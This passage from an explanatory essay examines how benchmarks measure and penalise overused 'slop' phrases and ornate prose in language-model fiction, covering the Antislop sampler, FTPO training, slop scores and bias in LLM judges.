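where each f is the number of uses per million words. If models write "a sense of unease" 40 times per million words and people write it twice, the ratio is 20. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, used a ratio of this type to collect overused words and word sequences. The largest values are startling. Paech et al., in *Antislop*, a paper on suppressing such phrases, report that some patterns are over 1,000 times more frequent in model text than in human text.

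Paech's toolkit finds words and phrases that language models overuse. The user has several models write stories, around 100 each in the example, and the software counts the words, leaving out numbers and very common words such as "the" and "and". It also counts pairs and triples of words after skipping the small words between them, so "her heart was pounding in her chest" becomes "heart pounding chest". It then merges the results from all the models, removes words that are naturally frequent in English, and keeps the most overused ones. It saves longer phrases in a separate file, exactly as the models wrote them.

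Which phrases count as overused depends heavily on the human text used for comparison. Suppose that models write "heart pounding chest" 20 times per million words, while people write it 10 times per million in thrillers and once per million in English generally. The ratio is 2 against thrillers and 20 against general English, so a list based on general English can flag the ordinary language of fiction as machine language. A sensible list also needs a minimum count, because a phrase that never occurs in the human sample has an infinite ratio even if a model used it only once.

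The ratio also doesn't measure quality. People who complain about slop usually mean more than repeated words. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with experts in language technology, writing and philosophy to identify a set of dimensions that make text seem like slop. Annotators' yes-or-no judgments of slop were somewhat subjective, but they correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance, which a count of words like "tapestry" doesn't measure.

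### The slop score, worked through

The current slop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines three rates:

slop score = 60W + 25C + 15T

W is the rate of slop words per 1,000 words. C is the rate of contrast patterns, such as "not X, but Y", per 1,000 characters. T is the rate of slop trigrams, the three-word sequences described above, per 1,000 words. Before adding them up, the software rescales each rate to a value between 0 and 1:

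rescaled rate = (rate − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the ends of a reference range, and any rate above it counts as 1. EQ-Bench's description of the slop column in version 3 mentions only words and phrases, so the contrast patterns may be specific to the newer score.

Here is an invented paragraph of 45 words and 230 characters:

> Marta's heart was pounding in her chest when she found the tapestry behind the wardrobe. It was not a hunting scene, but a map of the village, with her own street picked out in red wool. She put the kettle on and rang her brother.

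"Tapestry" is on the list of slop words. Suppose that "heart pounding chest", which Paech gives as an example of a trigram, is on the list of trigrams, and that nothing else in the paragraph counts. The calculation is then:

| Component | Count | Rate | Rescaled | Points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slop words | 1 | 22.2 per 1,000 words | 0.481 | 28.9 |
| Contrast patterns | 1 | 4.3 per 1,000 characters | 1 | 25.0 |
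| Slop trigrams | 1 | 22.2 per 1,000 words | 1 | 15.0 |
| **Slop score** | | | | **68.9** |

This paragraph scores high although nothing in it is purple. The pounding heart is a cliché, but the tapestry is an actual tapestry, and the contrast helps describe what is on it. The sentence in which the rain relinquishes its silver dominion would probably score close to zero, unless "dominion" or "sallied" were on a list.

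The rates are high partly because the paragraph is so short. If Marta's story continued for another 855 words with no slop phrases, its rate of slop words would fall from 22.2 to 1.1 per 1,000, and the other two rates would fall by about the same factor. A slop score is meant for a large body of text, where one mention of an actual tapestry hardly affects the result, but a model that uses the word in every third story stands out.

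The weights also affect what a developer would fix first. Contrast patterns such as "not X, but Y" are worth up to 25 points of the slop score, so a model could improve its score considerably by avoiding them, even if it kept all its ornate words.

### Separate checks in NC Bench

Novelcrafter, a company that makes software for fiction writers, includes a test called *Bad Writing Habits* in the creative writing part of its benchmark, *NC Bench*. The test checks stories for separate faults, including purple prose, clichés, "AI-ism" words, adverbs and names, weak dialogue tags, overuse of the passive, and filter words (such as "she saw" or "he felt", which put a character's perception between the reader and the event). In one scenario, a fantasy scene about entering an ancient ruin, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 both scored 87%.

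Checking for purple prose, clichés and AI-isms separately helps developers, because a single slop column doesn't distinguish ornate prose from stock phrasing. A model can overwrite in fresh language or use clichés in plain prose, and these problems need different fixes.

A check for listed words also works by counting, so metaphors don't affect its result. Purple prose is harder to detect this way because there is no list of purple words. A crude rule might count adjectives or figures of speech, but it would flag good ornate prose along with bad. Asking an LLM instead avoids that problem, but the result then depends on the judge's preferences again.

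The AI-isms have a score of their own. NC Bench's *AI-isms* ranks 118 models and lists this score as a subcategory of creative writing, so it presumably counts towards the creative writing score:

| Model | AI-isms | Creative writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Lite | 93.39% | 82.35% |
| GPT-5 | 92.05% | 86.87% |
| GPT-5.4 (with reasoning) | 91.56% | 91.17% |
| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Mini | 90.38% | 80.11% |

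The model that was best at avoiding AI-isms scored almost nine points lower than GPT-5.4 on creative writing overall. This shows that avoiding typical machine words and passing NC Bench's other checks are different skills. Because the creative writing score is built from the benchmark's own checks, the gap doesn't show which model a good editor would prefer.

Models score much lower on the word-frequency check than those totals suggest. In NC Bench's *AI-ism word frequency*, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35.0% and GPT-4o Mini, at one setting, 0.8%. A single model's scores can also vary widely. In the "Detailed Writing Rules" scenario, Seed 1.6 Flash had the best average, 66.2%, but its five scores ranged from 48% to 82%. GPT-5 Mini averaged 58.8%, with scores from 48% to 76%. The two ranges overlap so much that five scores are too few to say confidently which model avoids these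 words better.

### Mazur's move to pairwise comparison

Lech Mazur's story-writing benchmark has no criterion aimed specifically at ornate prose, at least among those that its maintainer and others describe. In the original design, which Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains, each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and each story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. Seven LLM graders then scored the stories on 16 questions about plot, atmosphere, originality, how well the story used each element, and similar qualities. The model's score was the average, from 0 to 10.

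Fitting ten compulsory elements into 450 words leaves little room for long descriptions. It may also encourage strained metaphors, since an easy way to get an unrelated object into a story is to compare something to it.

Using seven graders makes the scores steadier, but it doesn't remove a bias that the graders share. Write grader k's score for a story as

G_k = Q + b + e_k

where Q is the story's quality, b is a bias common to all the graders, and e_k is that grader's own error. Suppose that b is half a point for an ornate story and that the individual errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging seven graders cuts that error to 1/√7, or about 0.38 points. The bias is still half a point. In fact, it becomes easier to mistake for quality, because the graders agree about it.

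In April 2026 Mazur stopped using 0-to-10 scores for the main ranking. LLMs now compare two stories that had to include the same ten elements, and the benchmark calculates ratings from which story they prefer and by how much. It uses a Thurstone model, which is similar to Elo but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The software also measures and corrects for the evaluators' bias towards whichever story comes first.

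Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, stopped updating its copy of the benchmark as a result. The new ratings centre on zero and depend on which models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change even if its stories stay the same. That makes the ratings unusable in an index that needs a fixed scale. Epoch keeps the August 2025 leaderboard of 50 models and labels the benchmark "Flawed".

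Switching from rubric scores to pairwise comparison does less to correct a judge's preference for ornament than its uniform harshness. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* describes rubric scores as vulnerable to systematic bias and pairwise comparison as reducing it. That is right for uniform harshness, which doesn't affect which story wins, but a preference for ornament still favours the more ornate story. If two stories are equally good and the judge adds half a point for ornament, the ornate one has a half-point advantage under either method.

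Mazur also cannot correct for ornament the way he corrects for position. Swapping the order of two stories doesn't change their quality, so any change in the verdict must be bias. But making a story plainer may make it better or worse, so the right correction depends on how human readers judge the change.

### Kinds of penalty

A benchmark can combine several kinds of penalty, and more than one can apply to the same fault. For instance, the POLARIS rubric's deduction for overwrought language still depends on an LLM judge.

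| Kind of penalty | Example | What determines its size | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the judge | *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*: the two EQ-Bench criteria against verbosity and poetic overload | The judge's own reading of the story | Indirect, and other criteria can outweigh it |
| Displayed statistic | EQ-Bench's vocabulary, slop and repetition columns | A count of syllables, listed phrases or repeated words | None, though readers can take it into account |
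| Deduction from the score, by rule | NC Bench: the AI-isms subcategory | How often the text breaks the rule | Direct, if the subcategory counts towards the total |
| Deduction from the score, by a judge | POLARIS: points off for overwrought language | The judge's own reading, up to a fixed maximum | Direct, but only if the judge recognises the fault |

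## The view that suppressing overused phrases improves writing

Leaderboard penalties can lower a model's rank, but they don't change its stories. Paech et al. tried to remove overused phrases from the writing itself. Their *Antislop* paper, released in October 2025 and presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, is the main support for the view that these phrases are a real defect and that models can avoid them with little downside.

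### Why repetition is a defect

Readers won't mind a princess named Elara in one story, but they will find the name tedious if it keeps appearing in others. In 2,000 pieces of fiction by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, Paech et al. found "Elara" 85,513 times as often as in human text. "Unsettlingly" was 3,833 times as frequent and "shimmered" 2,882 times. The most overrepresented three-word sequence was "heart hammered ribs", which was 1,192 times as frequent.

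Ratios this large partly reflect how rarely people use the name or phrase, so plain counts are easier to interpret. One version of Mistral Small produced the sequence "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 writing prompts. Switching to another model doesn't help much. Of 67 models, 98.5% had "flickered" among their 120 most overused words, and 68.7% had "voice barely whisper" among their 40 most overused three-word sequences.

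High counts of a phrase don't prove that readers object to it. The closest human evidence for fiction is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. When the models had only been prompted, expert readers were less likely to choose an excerpt the more confident a detector was that a machine had written it. Stylistic features, particularly the density of clichés, statistically accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After the models had trained on a single author's books, the share fell to 1.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. So clichés probably do make expert readers less likely to choose an excerpt, but most of the penalty came from other factors. General readers didn't penalise machine-like text.

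Overuse can also make an ordinary phrase annoying to readers of scientific papers. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted the phrase "rather than" in computational linguistics papers and found it seven times as frequent in 2026 as in 2019. Two of them labelled a sample of its uses as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers the uses came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom agreed on which ones, but each was annoyed by at least one use in about half of the 2026 papers. Both annotators already disliked the habit, so other readers may be more tolerant.

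### How the Antislop sampler works

A sampler is the software that picks each token from the probabilities a language model assigns. The Antislop sampler adds a way of going back:

1. The model generates text as usual, while the software records each token and the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. After each token, the software checks whether the text now contains a banned word, phrase or pattern.
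3. If it does, the software returns to the first token of the banned phrase and discards the text from that point on.
4. It makes that first token less likely.
5. It picks again from the adjusted probabilities, and generation resumes.

The fourth step follows a simple formula,

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (practically a complete ban).

Suppose that "barely above a whisper" is on the list, and a model has just written "The well is dry, she said, her voice barely above a whisper." The software goes back to the word "barely". With s = 0.4, it multiplies that word's probability by 10⁻⁴. The min_p filter then removes every word less than a tenth as likely as the likeliest one. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the calculation looks like this:

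| Next word after "her voice" | Original probability | After the penalty | Chance of being picked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| barely | 0.80 | 0.00008 | 0% |
| flat | 0.08 | 0.08 | 47% |
| hoarse | 0.05 | 0.05 | 29% |
| steady | 0.04 | 0.04 | 24% |
| All others, each below 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0% |

The likeliest remaining word is "flat", so the filter removes any word with a probability below 0.008. The story might continue with "her voice flat", which is shorter and, to most editors, better. However, the sampler picked "flat" from the words the model had already scored as likely, without assessing whether it was good.

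The ban is deliberately soft because the banned word is sometimes the right one. Paech et al. describe a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model starts with "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, with "Mural" next at 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural", so the filter removes "Mural" and the model still writes about tapestry. The software then ignores the violation at that position to prevent an endless loop.

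Fiction is less predictable. If a character looks behind a wardrobe, the model might assign a painting or a door almost the same probability as a tapestry, so a sampler that bans "tapestry" would change what she finds. This may not harm the story, but banning words can change the plot as well as the style.

Plain token banning is much cruder than the Antislop sampler, because it forbids a token everywhere. If a model stores "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning the word by its first token also bans every other word that begins with the token "cat". The Antislop sampler acts only after the whole phrase has appeared, so it can ban "barely above a whisper" and still allow "barely audible".

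The main drawback is slower generation. Going back and trying again can happen hundreds of times in one text, and it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech et al. describe these as worst cases, since few users would need such long lists.

### Final Token Preference Optimization

To avoid that drawback, Paech et al. also trained the model itself to use overused phrases less. Preference training usually starts with two complete responses to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. This can change the probability of any word in either response, including words nobody objected to.

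Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains on only the next token of an unfinished text. Each training example has three parts:

- the prompt and the story so far, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
- a rejected token, such as "Elara"
- several chosen tokens, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

The sampler produces these examples automatically. Each time it goes back, it records the token that began the banned phrase and the plausible alternatives. No person or judge decides that Nadia is a better name than Elara, so the training contains no literary judgment beyond the list of banned phrases. Having several chosen tokens matters because a single replacement could become overused too.

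FTPO then changes the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. For each chosen token, the training penalty is

log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where Δ is the chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's, and m is the required margin. Suppose that the margin is 2 and that the model gives "Elara" a logit of 9 and "Nadia" a logit of 6. The gap is −3 and the penalty is about 5.0. If training moves the logits to 7 and 8, the gap is +1 and the penalty falls to 1.3. Once the gap reaches 2, "Nadia" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara", and that pair drops out of the calculation.

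Two further penalties keep the model close to its original state. One strongly discourages changes to the logits of tokens outside the example. The other lets the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change somewhat before it applies. When Paech et al. effectively disabled the point at which training on a pair stops, the model began repeating single words and its writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100.

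### What suppression did to the writing

A lower count of banned phrases doesn't show that a text has improved. In *Science or Slop?* (2026), a system that revised scientific papers to reduce their slop removed a redundant sentence along with four citations, so the redundancy score reached zero while the paper lost its credit to earlier work. Paech et al. therefore also measured writing quality, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and performance on general benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

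| Version | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 phrases | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
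| DPO, 4,000 phrases | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

The sampler removed all the banned phrases and left writing quality slightly above the original. Token banning with 8,000 patterns reduced quality to 28. On two other models, FTPO removed 89% of the phrases from Mistral Small and 66% from Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model was more easily damaged and needed gentler training.

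FTPO clearly did less harm than DPO, but the difference is a little less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports 90% suppression with a quality loss of under 1% for FTPO, compared with 80% suppression and a 15% loss for DPO. With the longest list of phrases, FTPO removed only two percentage points more of them than DPO did. With the shortest list, FTPO lowered Gemma's scores by 3.1 points on MMLU and 3.8 on long stories.

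The comparison also depends on how DPO is set up. Paech et al. used the same single-token examples for both methods, so the table doesn't show how DPO would perform if trained on whole texts. The table also reflects a DPO setting that lets the model change a good deal. With a stricter setting and a list of 1,000 items, DPO suppressed 74.7% of the banned phrases and reduced writing quality by less than 1%. FTPO suppressed substantially more on the same data, 94.4%, but DPO doesn't have to reduce quality as much as it does in the table.

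Lexical diversity is mainly useful here for detecting damage. A model whose score falls to 74 has probably started repeating itself, but a score above 100 doesn't necessarily mean better writing. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared 18 models with human writers in emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. By its measure, every model had a more diverse vocabulary than the human writers in every category. Purple prose could also score well, since it uses many different rare words.

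### Harmless or better?

These numbers are good evidence that FTPO can remove stock phrases without seriously damaging a model, but much weaker evidence that it improves the writing. Across the five FTPO models for which Paech et al. report scores, writing-quality scores rose by an average of 0.2 points out of 100, while scores for long stories fell by 0.7. If slop is a serious defect, removing most of it should have raised the scores more.

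One explanation is that the measurement couldn't detect the improvement. The writing-quality rubric has six criteria: spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. None specifically covers clichés or originality. The rubric is reasonable for checking whether training has broken a model, but a competent story full of clichés such as whispers and hammering hearts could still score well.

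The judge also read each story separately, so it could detect that a phrase appeared four times in one story, but not that the same phrase appeared in the other 999. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training has a similar limitation, because comparing two responses can reward a phrase that sounds good once without accounting for how tiresome it becomes over a long text.

### Checking the remedy with an LLM judge

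Another problem is that the judges were language models. GPT-5 scored writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. Paech et al. had not repeated the quality measurements with human raters, but they encourage others to do so.

If the judge has a taste that readers don't share, its score can't show how readers would respond to the change. In the terms used earlier for ornament bias,

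change in judge's score = change in readers' score + change in judge's bias

Suppose readers would give the cleaned-up stories 4 points more, but the judge's bias toward stock phrases had added 4 points to the originals. The judge would score both versions the same, hiding a real improvement. It would also score them the same if readers saw no difference and it had no bias. The error could also go the other way. If the model replaced "barely above a whisper" with "a moth dying against glass", readers might prefer the cliché while the judge gave the replacement a higher score. Heilig's tests make this a reasonable worry, since GPT-5 was one of the models he found giving high marks to ornate nonsense.

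A model doesn't necessarily reward the kind of writing it produces. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied two families of small models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely increased how much they favored predictable writing as judges. This is some reason to doubt that GPT-5 must reward slop, although a result from small models may not apply to it.

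How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. When DPO or token banning damaged Gemma, it produced severe repetition, misspelling and incoherence, which almost any reader would dislike. The fall in lexical diversity was measured by counting words, so no judge's taste affected it. An LLM judge is probably good enough to show that FTPO beats DPO at the settings in the table, but it isn't good enough to settle whether readers would notice a gain or loss of one point.

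A human check would be quite practical. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced words with synonyms to test whether judges still favoured their own answers. To check that the new words hadn't made the answers worse, the researchers hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions. Five people judged each pair, and overall they saw no difference in quality. The same procedure would work for stories before and after FTPO. The result is also a reason not to expect a large effect, because people may hardly notice when a few words in a text change.

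### Later tests

In July 2026, Paech reported a new use for the method in Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. Small reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage until they run out of space. Training against the tokens that start these loops reduced the rate of looping from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of Liquid AI's models, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Both models scored higher on benchmarks because they got stuck less often.

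This is good evidence that FTPO can fix a specific habit, and it depends much less on anyone's taste in prose. But it isn't an independent replication, and stopping a model from looping on maths problems doesn't make it better at writing fiction. Liquid AI also found that training for too long often created new loops, and that fixing the first set could expose other tokens that started loops elsewhere.

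Something similar happens with characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested ways to reduce repeated names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. A version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO used the names on its banned list less, but other names became more frequent. When the researchers also told it to avoid its 20 most common names, it switched to Fitzwilliam, which it used 51 times. The FTPO model was also the only one tested that relied less on stock sentence openings. Their concentration in English was about half the usual level, though one common Spanish opening remained.

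Paech et al. anticipated this problem. Their software can analyse the cleaned-up output and add newly overused phrases to the list. But the settings they published for the 2,000-phrase version of Gemma add no new phrases in the second round.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also asked three people, including the first author, to compare pairs of stories without knowing how each was made. These comparisons tested methods of varying names other than FTPO. The main method has the model write a story with blanks for the names and propose several sets of names, then rejects any set with an overused name. The readers found these names more natural than those in ordinary stories in six of the eight pairs where a majority had a preference. They favoured the ordinary stories for creativity in seven of ten. Neither result was statistically significant.

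The readers did significantly prefer one method's stories to ordinary ones when asked which they would rather read. In that method, a second model checks the names and requests changes. Its stories won eight of the nine decided pairs (p = 0.039). But the researchers made nine such comparisons, and if none of the methods made any difference, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be up to 30%.

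Roongta and colleagues used a larger group, asking visitors to their website to compare two responses to the same task and pick the sloppier one or mark both. The visitors' choices were too noisy to confirm or contradict a ranking based on measures of length, repeated openings, paragraph rhythm and stock constructions.

Both tests showed people one pair of texts at a time. This is a poor way to test for slop, because a reader who sees only one character named Elara has no reason to object to the name. A better test would give each reader ten stories from a model before FTPO and ten from the same model afterwards, on matching prompts, and ask which set they would rather continue reading. The readers could also judge the first pair before seeing the rest. If they had no preference after one pair but preferred the FTPO stories after ten, that would be direct evidence that repetition is the defect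 and that removing it helps.

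## The view that penalties hide the bias without correcting it

Even if removing stock phrases makes a model's stories less tiresome, a judge that prefers ornate prose may go on preferring it. A slop penalty could also make that preference harder to notice. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. A slop list measures how often models use a phrase, not how good the phrase is.
2. A model can write ornate prose without using any phrase on the list.
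3. If developers select a model on the judge's score minus a slop penalty, it will therefore move to fresh ornament.
4. The judge's preference for ornament stays as it was.

If all four are true, slop scores can keep falling while purple prose keeps winning.

### Three texts and a slop penalty

Suppose that a judge's score is a text's quality plus a bonus for ornament that readers wouldn't give. A leaderboard then deducts 0.6 points for each slop phrase:

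| Text | Quality | Ornament bonus | Slop phrases | Score before penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (plain) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B (ornate, stock phrases) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| C (ornate, fresh phrases) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Text A is the best of the three, but it ranks last before the penalty is applied. The penalty improves the ranking by moving A above B. C still beats A by two points, and a larger penalty wouldn't help, because C has no slop phrases to penalise.

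Only shrinking the bonus can put A first. If a correction removes a share k of every text's ornament bonus, A's lead over C is 2 − 4(1 − k), which is positive when k is more than one half. An imperfect correction can therefore be enough, since removing 60% of the bonus would put A ahead by 0.4 points.

### What a slop list measures

A slop list measures frequency by definition. The best reply is that frequency may still be a decent guide to quality, because many of the phrases that models overuse are clichés and because repetition is itself a fault.

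Some evidence for this reply comes from AI detectors, which, like slop scores, measure how much a text resembles machine writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) assembled 4,729 pairs of texts in which people had chosen the better one. Choosing the text that Pangram, a commercial detector, rated as more human-looking matched people's choices in 65.0% of pairs. GPT-4o, when asked to judge the writing, matched them in only 40.9%.

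But the detector's success came from pairs of one human text and one machine text. When people had written both texts, it was right 47.3% of the time, no better than guessing. So resemblance to machine writing is a good guide to quality when the machine text is the worse one, but a poor guide for ranking machine-written stories against each other, as leaderboards do.

Shaib and colleagues tested how well automatic measures of a text predict whether experts call it slop. Three professional copy-editors read news articles and answers to search queries, labelled each text as slop or not, and marked the problem passages. The researchers measured success by the chance that a text labelled slop gets a higher score than one that isn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best results were 0.64 and 0.68, depending on the statistical method. Both came from features of sentence structure,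 such as how deeply clauses nest, which did better than features of vocabulary.

This result is only weak evidence against word counts, because the editors agreed about as much as chance would predict on which texts were slop. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is chance, and no measure could predict such a label well. They agreed much more about where the problems were, with 64–80% overlap between the passages they marked. The vocabulary features were also general ones, such as word length and the share of words that occur only once. A list of known slop phrases might do better.

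Shaib and colleagues collected definitions of slop from 19 experts. Nine mentioned irrelevant content and seven mentioned repetition, but only one mentioned needlessly complex words. To these experts, slop is mostly text with little substance. A slop score would miss much of what they described, and most of it isn't purple prose either.

There is little direct evidence on whether slop scores wrongly penalise good human prose. Typical human prose should score low, because the list keeps only phrases that are rare in a sample of human writing. False positives should mainly affect people whose writing differs from that sample, such as a historical novelist who describes tapestries or an essayist who often uses "not X, but Y". Shaib and colleagues show a human-written news article with slop marked in it, but people made those marks, so the example doesn't provide an error rate for phrase lists.

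A slop score would also mark down people who have learned to write from chatbots for their phrasing, however good their stories were. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* describes such writers, often learners of English in India, China or Africa, whose own prose reads like ChatGPT's. One could estimate the error rate by running a slop score on prize-winning stories from before 2022 and counting how many score worse than the average model.

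### Where the ornament goes

Ornate prose can avoid every phrase on a slop list. The earlier sentence about a house that holds an absence as a bell holds its hum, for example, contains none. But fresh ornament may be hard for models to produce. When the Antislop sampler blocks "barely above a whisper", the next most likely word may be a plain one like "flat". If this is typical, a slop penalty would reduce ornament as well as repetition.

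Maintainers can also add phrases to the list as models start to overuse them. The list would always lag behind the models' output, but a model that had to keep producing new images would at least stop repeating itself. Readers may well prefer those images to the stock ones, in which case C's quality in the example should be higher than B's.

Whether a model moves to new kinds of ornament depends on how hard developers select for a high score. For chatbot answers, that pressure can be strong. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a GPT-4 model compare answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise cut the rate to 22.9%. When scores were corrected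 for length, the models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences. This is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers, but doesn't prove it.

The best reply is that a leaderboard usually averages over many stories, and the average can be right even when some stories escape the penalty. Suppose half of a model's stories are like A, 45% are like B and 5% are like C. After the penalty, its ornate stories average 7.3 points, below the 8 points for A. A leaderboard would therefore rank a model that always wrote plainly above one that always wrote ornately, with B and C in the same ratio.

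The result changes when a developer selects the best story. If the mixed model writes 20 stories, the chance that at least one is like C is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a story like C wins whenever it appears. If the developer trains the model on the winners, stories like C will become more common. So the same penalty can work well for ranking models but fail once developers train against it.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* argues that any quality score for a single piece of fiction will fail in this way, and that benchmarks should assess a model's outputs together. A slop score does cover multiple stories, but the judge's score is what rewards C. EQ-Bench avoids the problem in one respect, because its slop column doesn't affect the rating and so creates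 no direct pressure to replace stock ornament with fresh ornament.

A penalty deducted after the verdict can't change the judge's own preference. It could still correct the scores if it matched the size of the error, just as people can use a thermometer that always reads two degrees high by subtracting two. But a slop penalty depends on something other than the size of the error.

### Telling the judge not to reward flowery prose

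Instructions such as EQ-Bench's criteria against verbosity and poetic overload could in principle help a judge catch new kinds of ornate writing that no list contains. But an instruction may change what the judge writes about a story without changing the score.

Take the two sentences about Ana in the rain, which an imaginary judge scored 8.0 and 6.5. Here is what could happen after a maintainer tells it not to reward flowery prose:

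| Outcome | Ornate | Plain | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No instruction | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the explanation changes | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| The judge becomes stricter about everything | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| The judge rewards ornament less | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looked only at the ornate sentence would see the same one-point drop in the last two rows and might conclude that the instruction had worked in both.

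A penalty for purple prose could plausibly make the judge stricter in general. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) reports that a GPT judge gave the same answers systematically lower scores under a detailed rubric than under a minimal prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even reordering the rubric or changing the score labels shifted scores. A proper test therefore needs a plain version of each story and a control instruction unrelated to ornament.

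No published test of this kind seems to exist for flowery prose in fiction. The closest evidence concerns formatting. *Judging the Judges* measured style bias as the share of verdicts for answers with headings and lists minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered the bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60 and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49. People in the study chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. If they called no ties, that is 0.14 on this scale, and most of each model's excess over the human figure remained after the change.

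A more elaborate method combined step-by-step analysis with a rubric and ran each pair in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on a set of ordinary chatbot questions from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73. So a better prompt can make a judge agree with people more often without reducing its style bias. *Judging the Judges* recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, but it doesn't test that instruction.

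An instruction that names the fault might work better than a general request to think step by step. But a judge can only discount what it recognises, and gratuitous metaphors are much harder to spot than headings. Shaib and colleagues gave three models the full guide that their copy-editors had used, which warns against flowery language and too many rare words. The models called 3–8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about a third of them slop, and the models agreed with the editors no more than chance would predict. The editors also disagreed with each other, which explains part of the low agreement, but not why the models were so much more lenient.

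When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the reasoning became more like the human explanations, but the marked passages stayed largely the same. This is fairly direct evidence that prompting can improve the explanation more than the judgment, although the texts were not fiction.

An instruction can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models penalise long answers, and that efforts to remove a preference for length can leave a model scoring short wrong answers above correct ones. A judge that penalised every metaphor would mark down the "red-gold rumpus" in the *New Yorker* sunset along with the weeping chairs.

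Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, provide a measure that would suit a test of instructions. They change one surface feature of an answer and compute

robustness rate = pairs with the same verdict before and after the change / all pairs

They also rerun the judge on unchanged answers to see how often it reverses itself by chance. For fiction, a researcher could make the losing story in each pair more ornate and compare the robustness rate with and without the instruction. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) has a model add a few scholarly terms to an answer while keeping its content. The researcher could edit the stories the same way, but have the model add metaphors instead.

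However, a perfect robustness rate shouldn't be the goal. Unlike a fake citation, which never improves an answer, a metaphor can improve a story, so the verdict should sometimes change. The researcher would still need readers to judge when it should.

### Adjusting the scores for style

A statistical adjustment leaves the judge alone and estimates what it would have chosen if the texts had matched on some feature. Dubois and colleagues did this for length in AlpacaEval. In simplified form, they fitted the judge's verdicts to

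P(model beats baseline) = σ(m + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + d)

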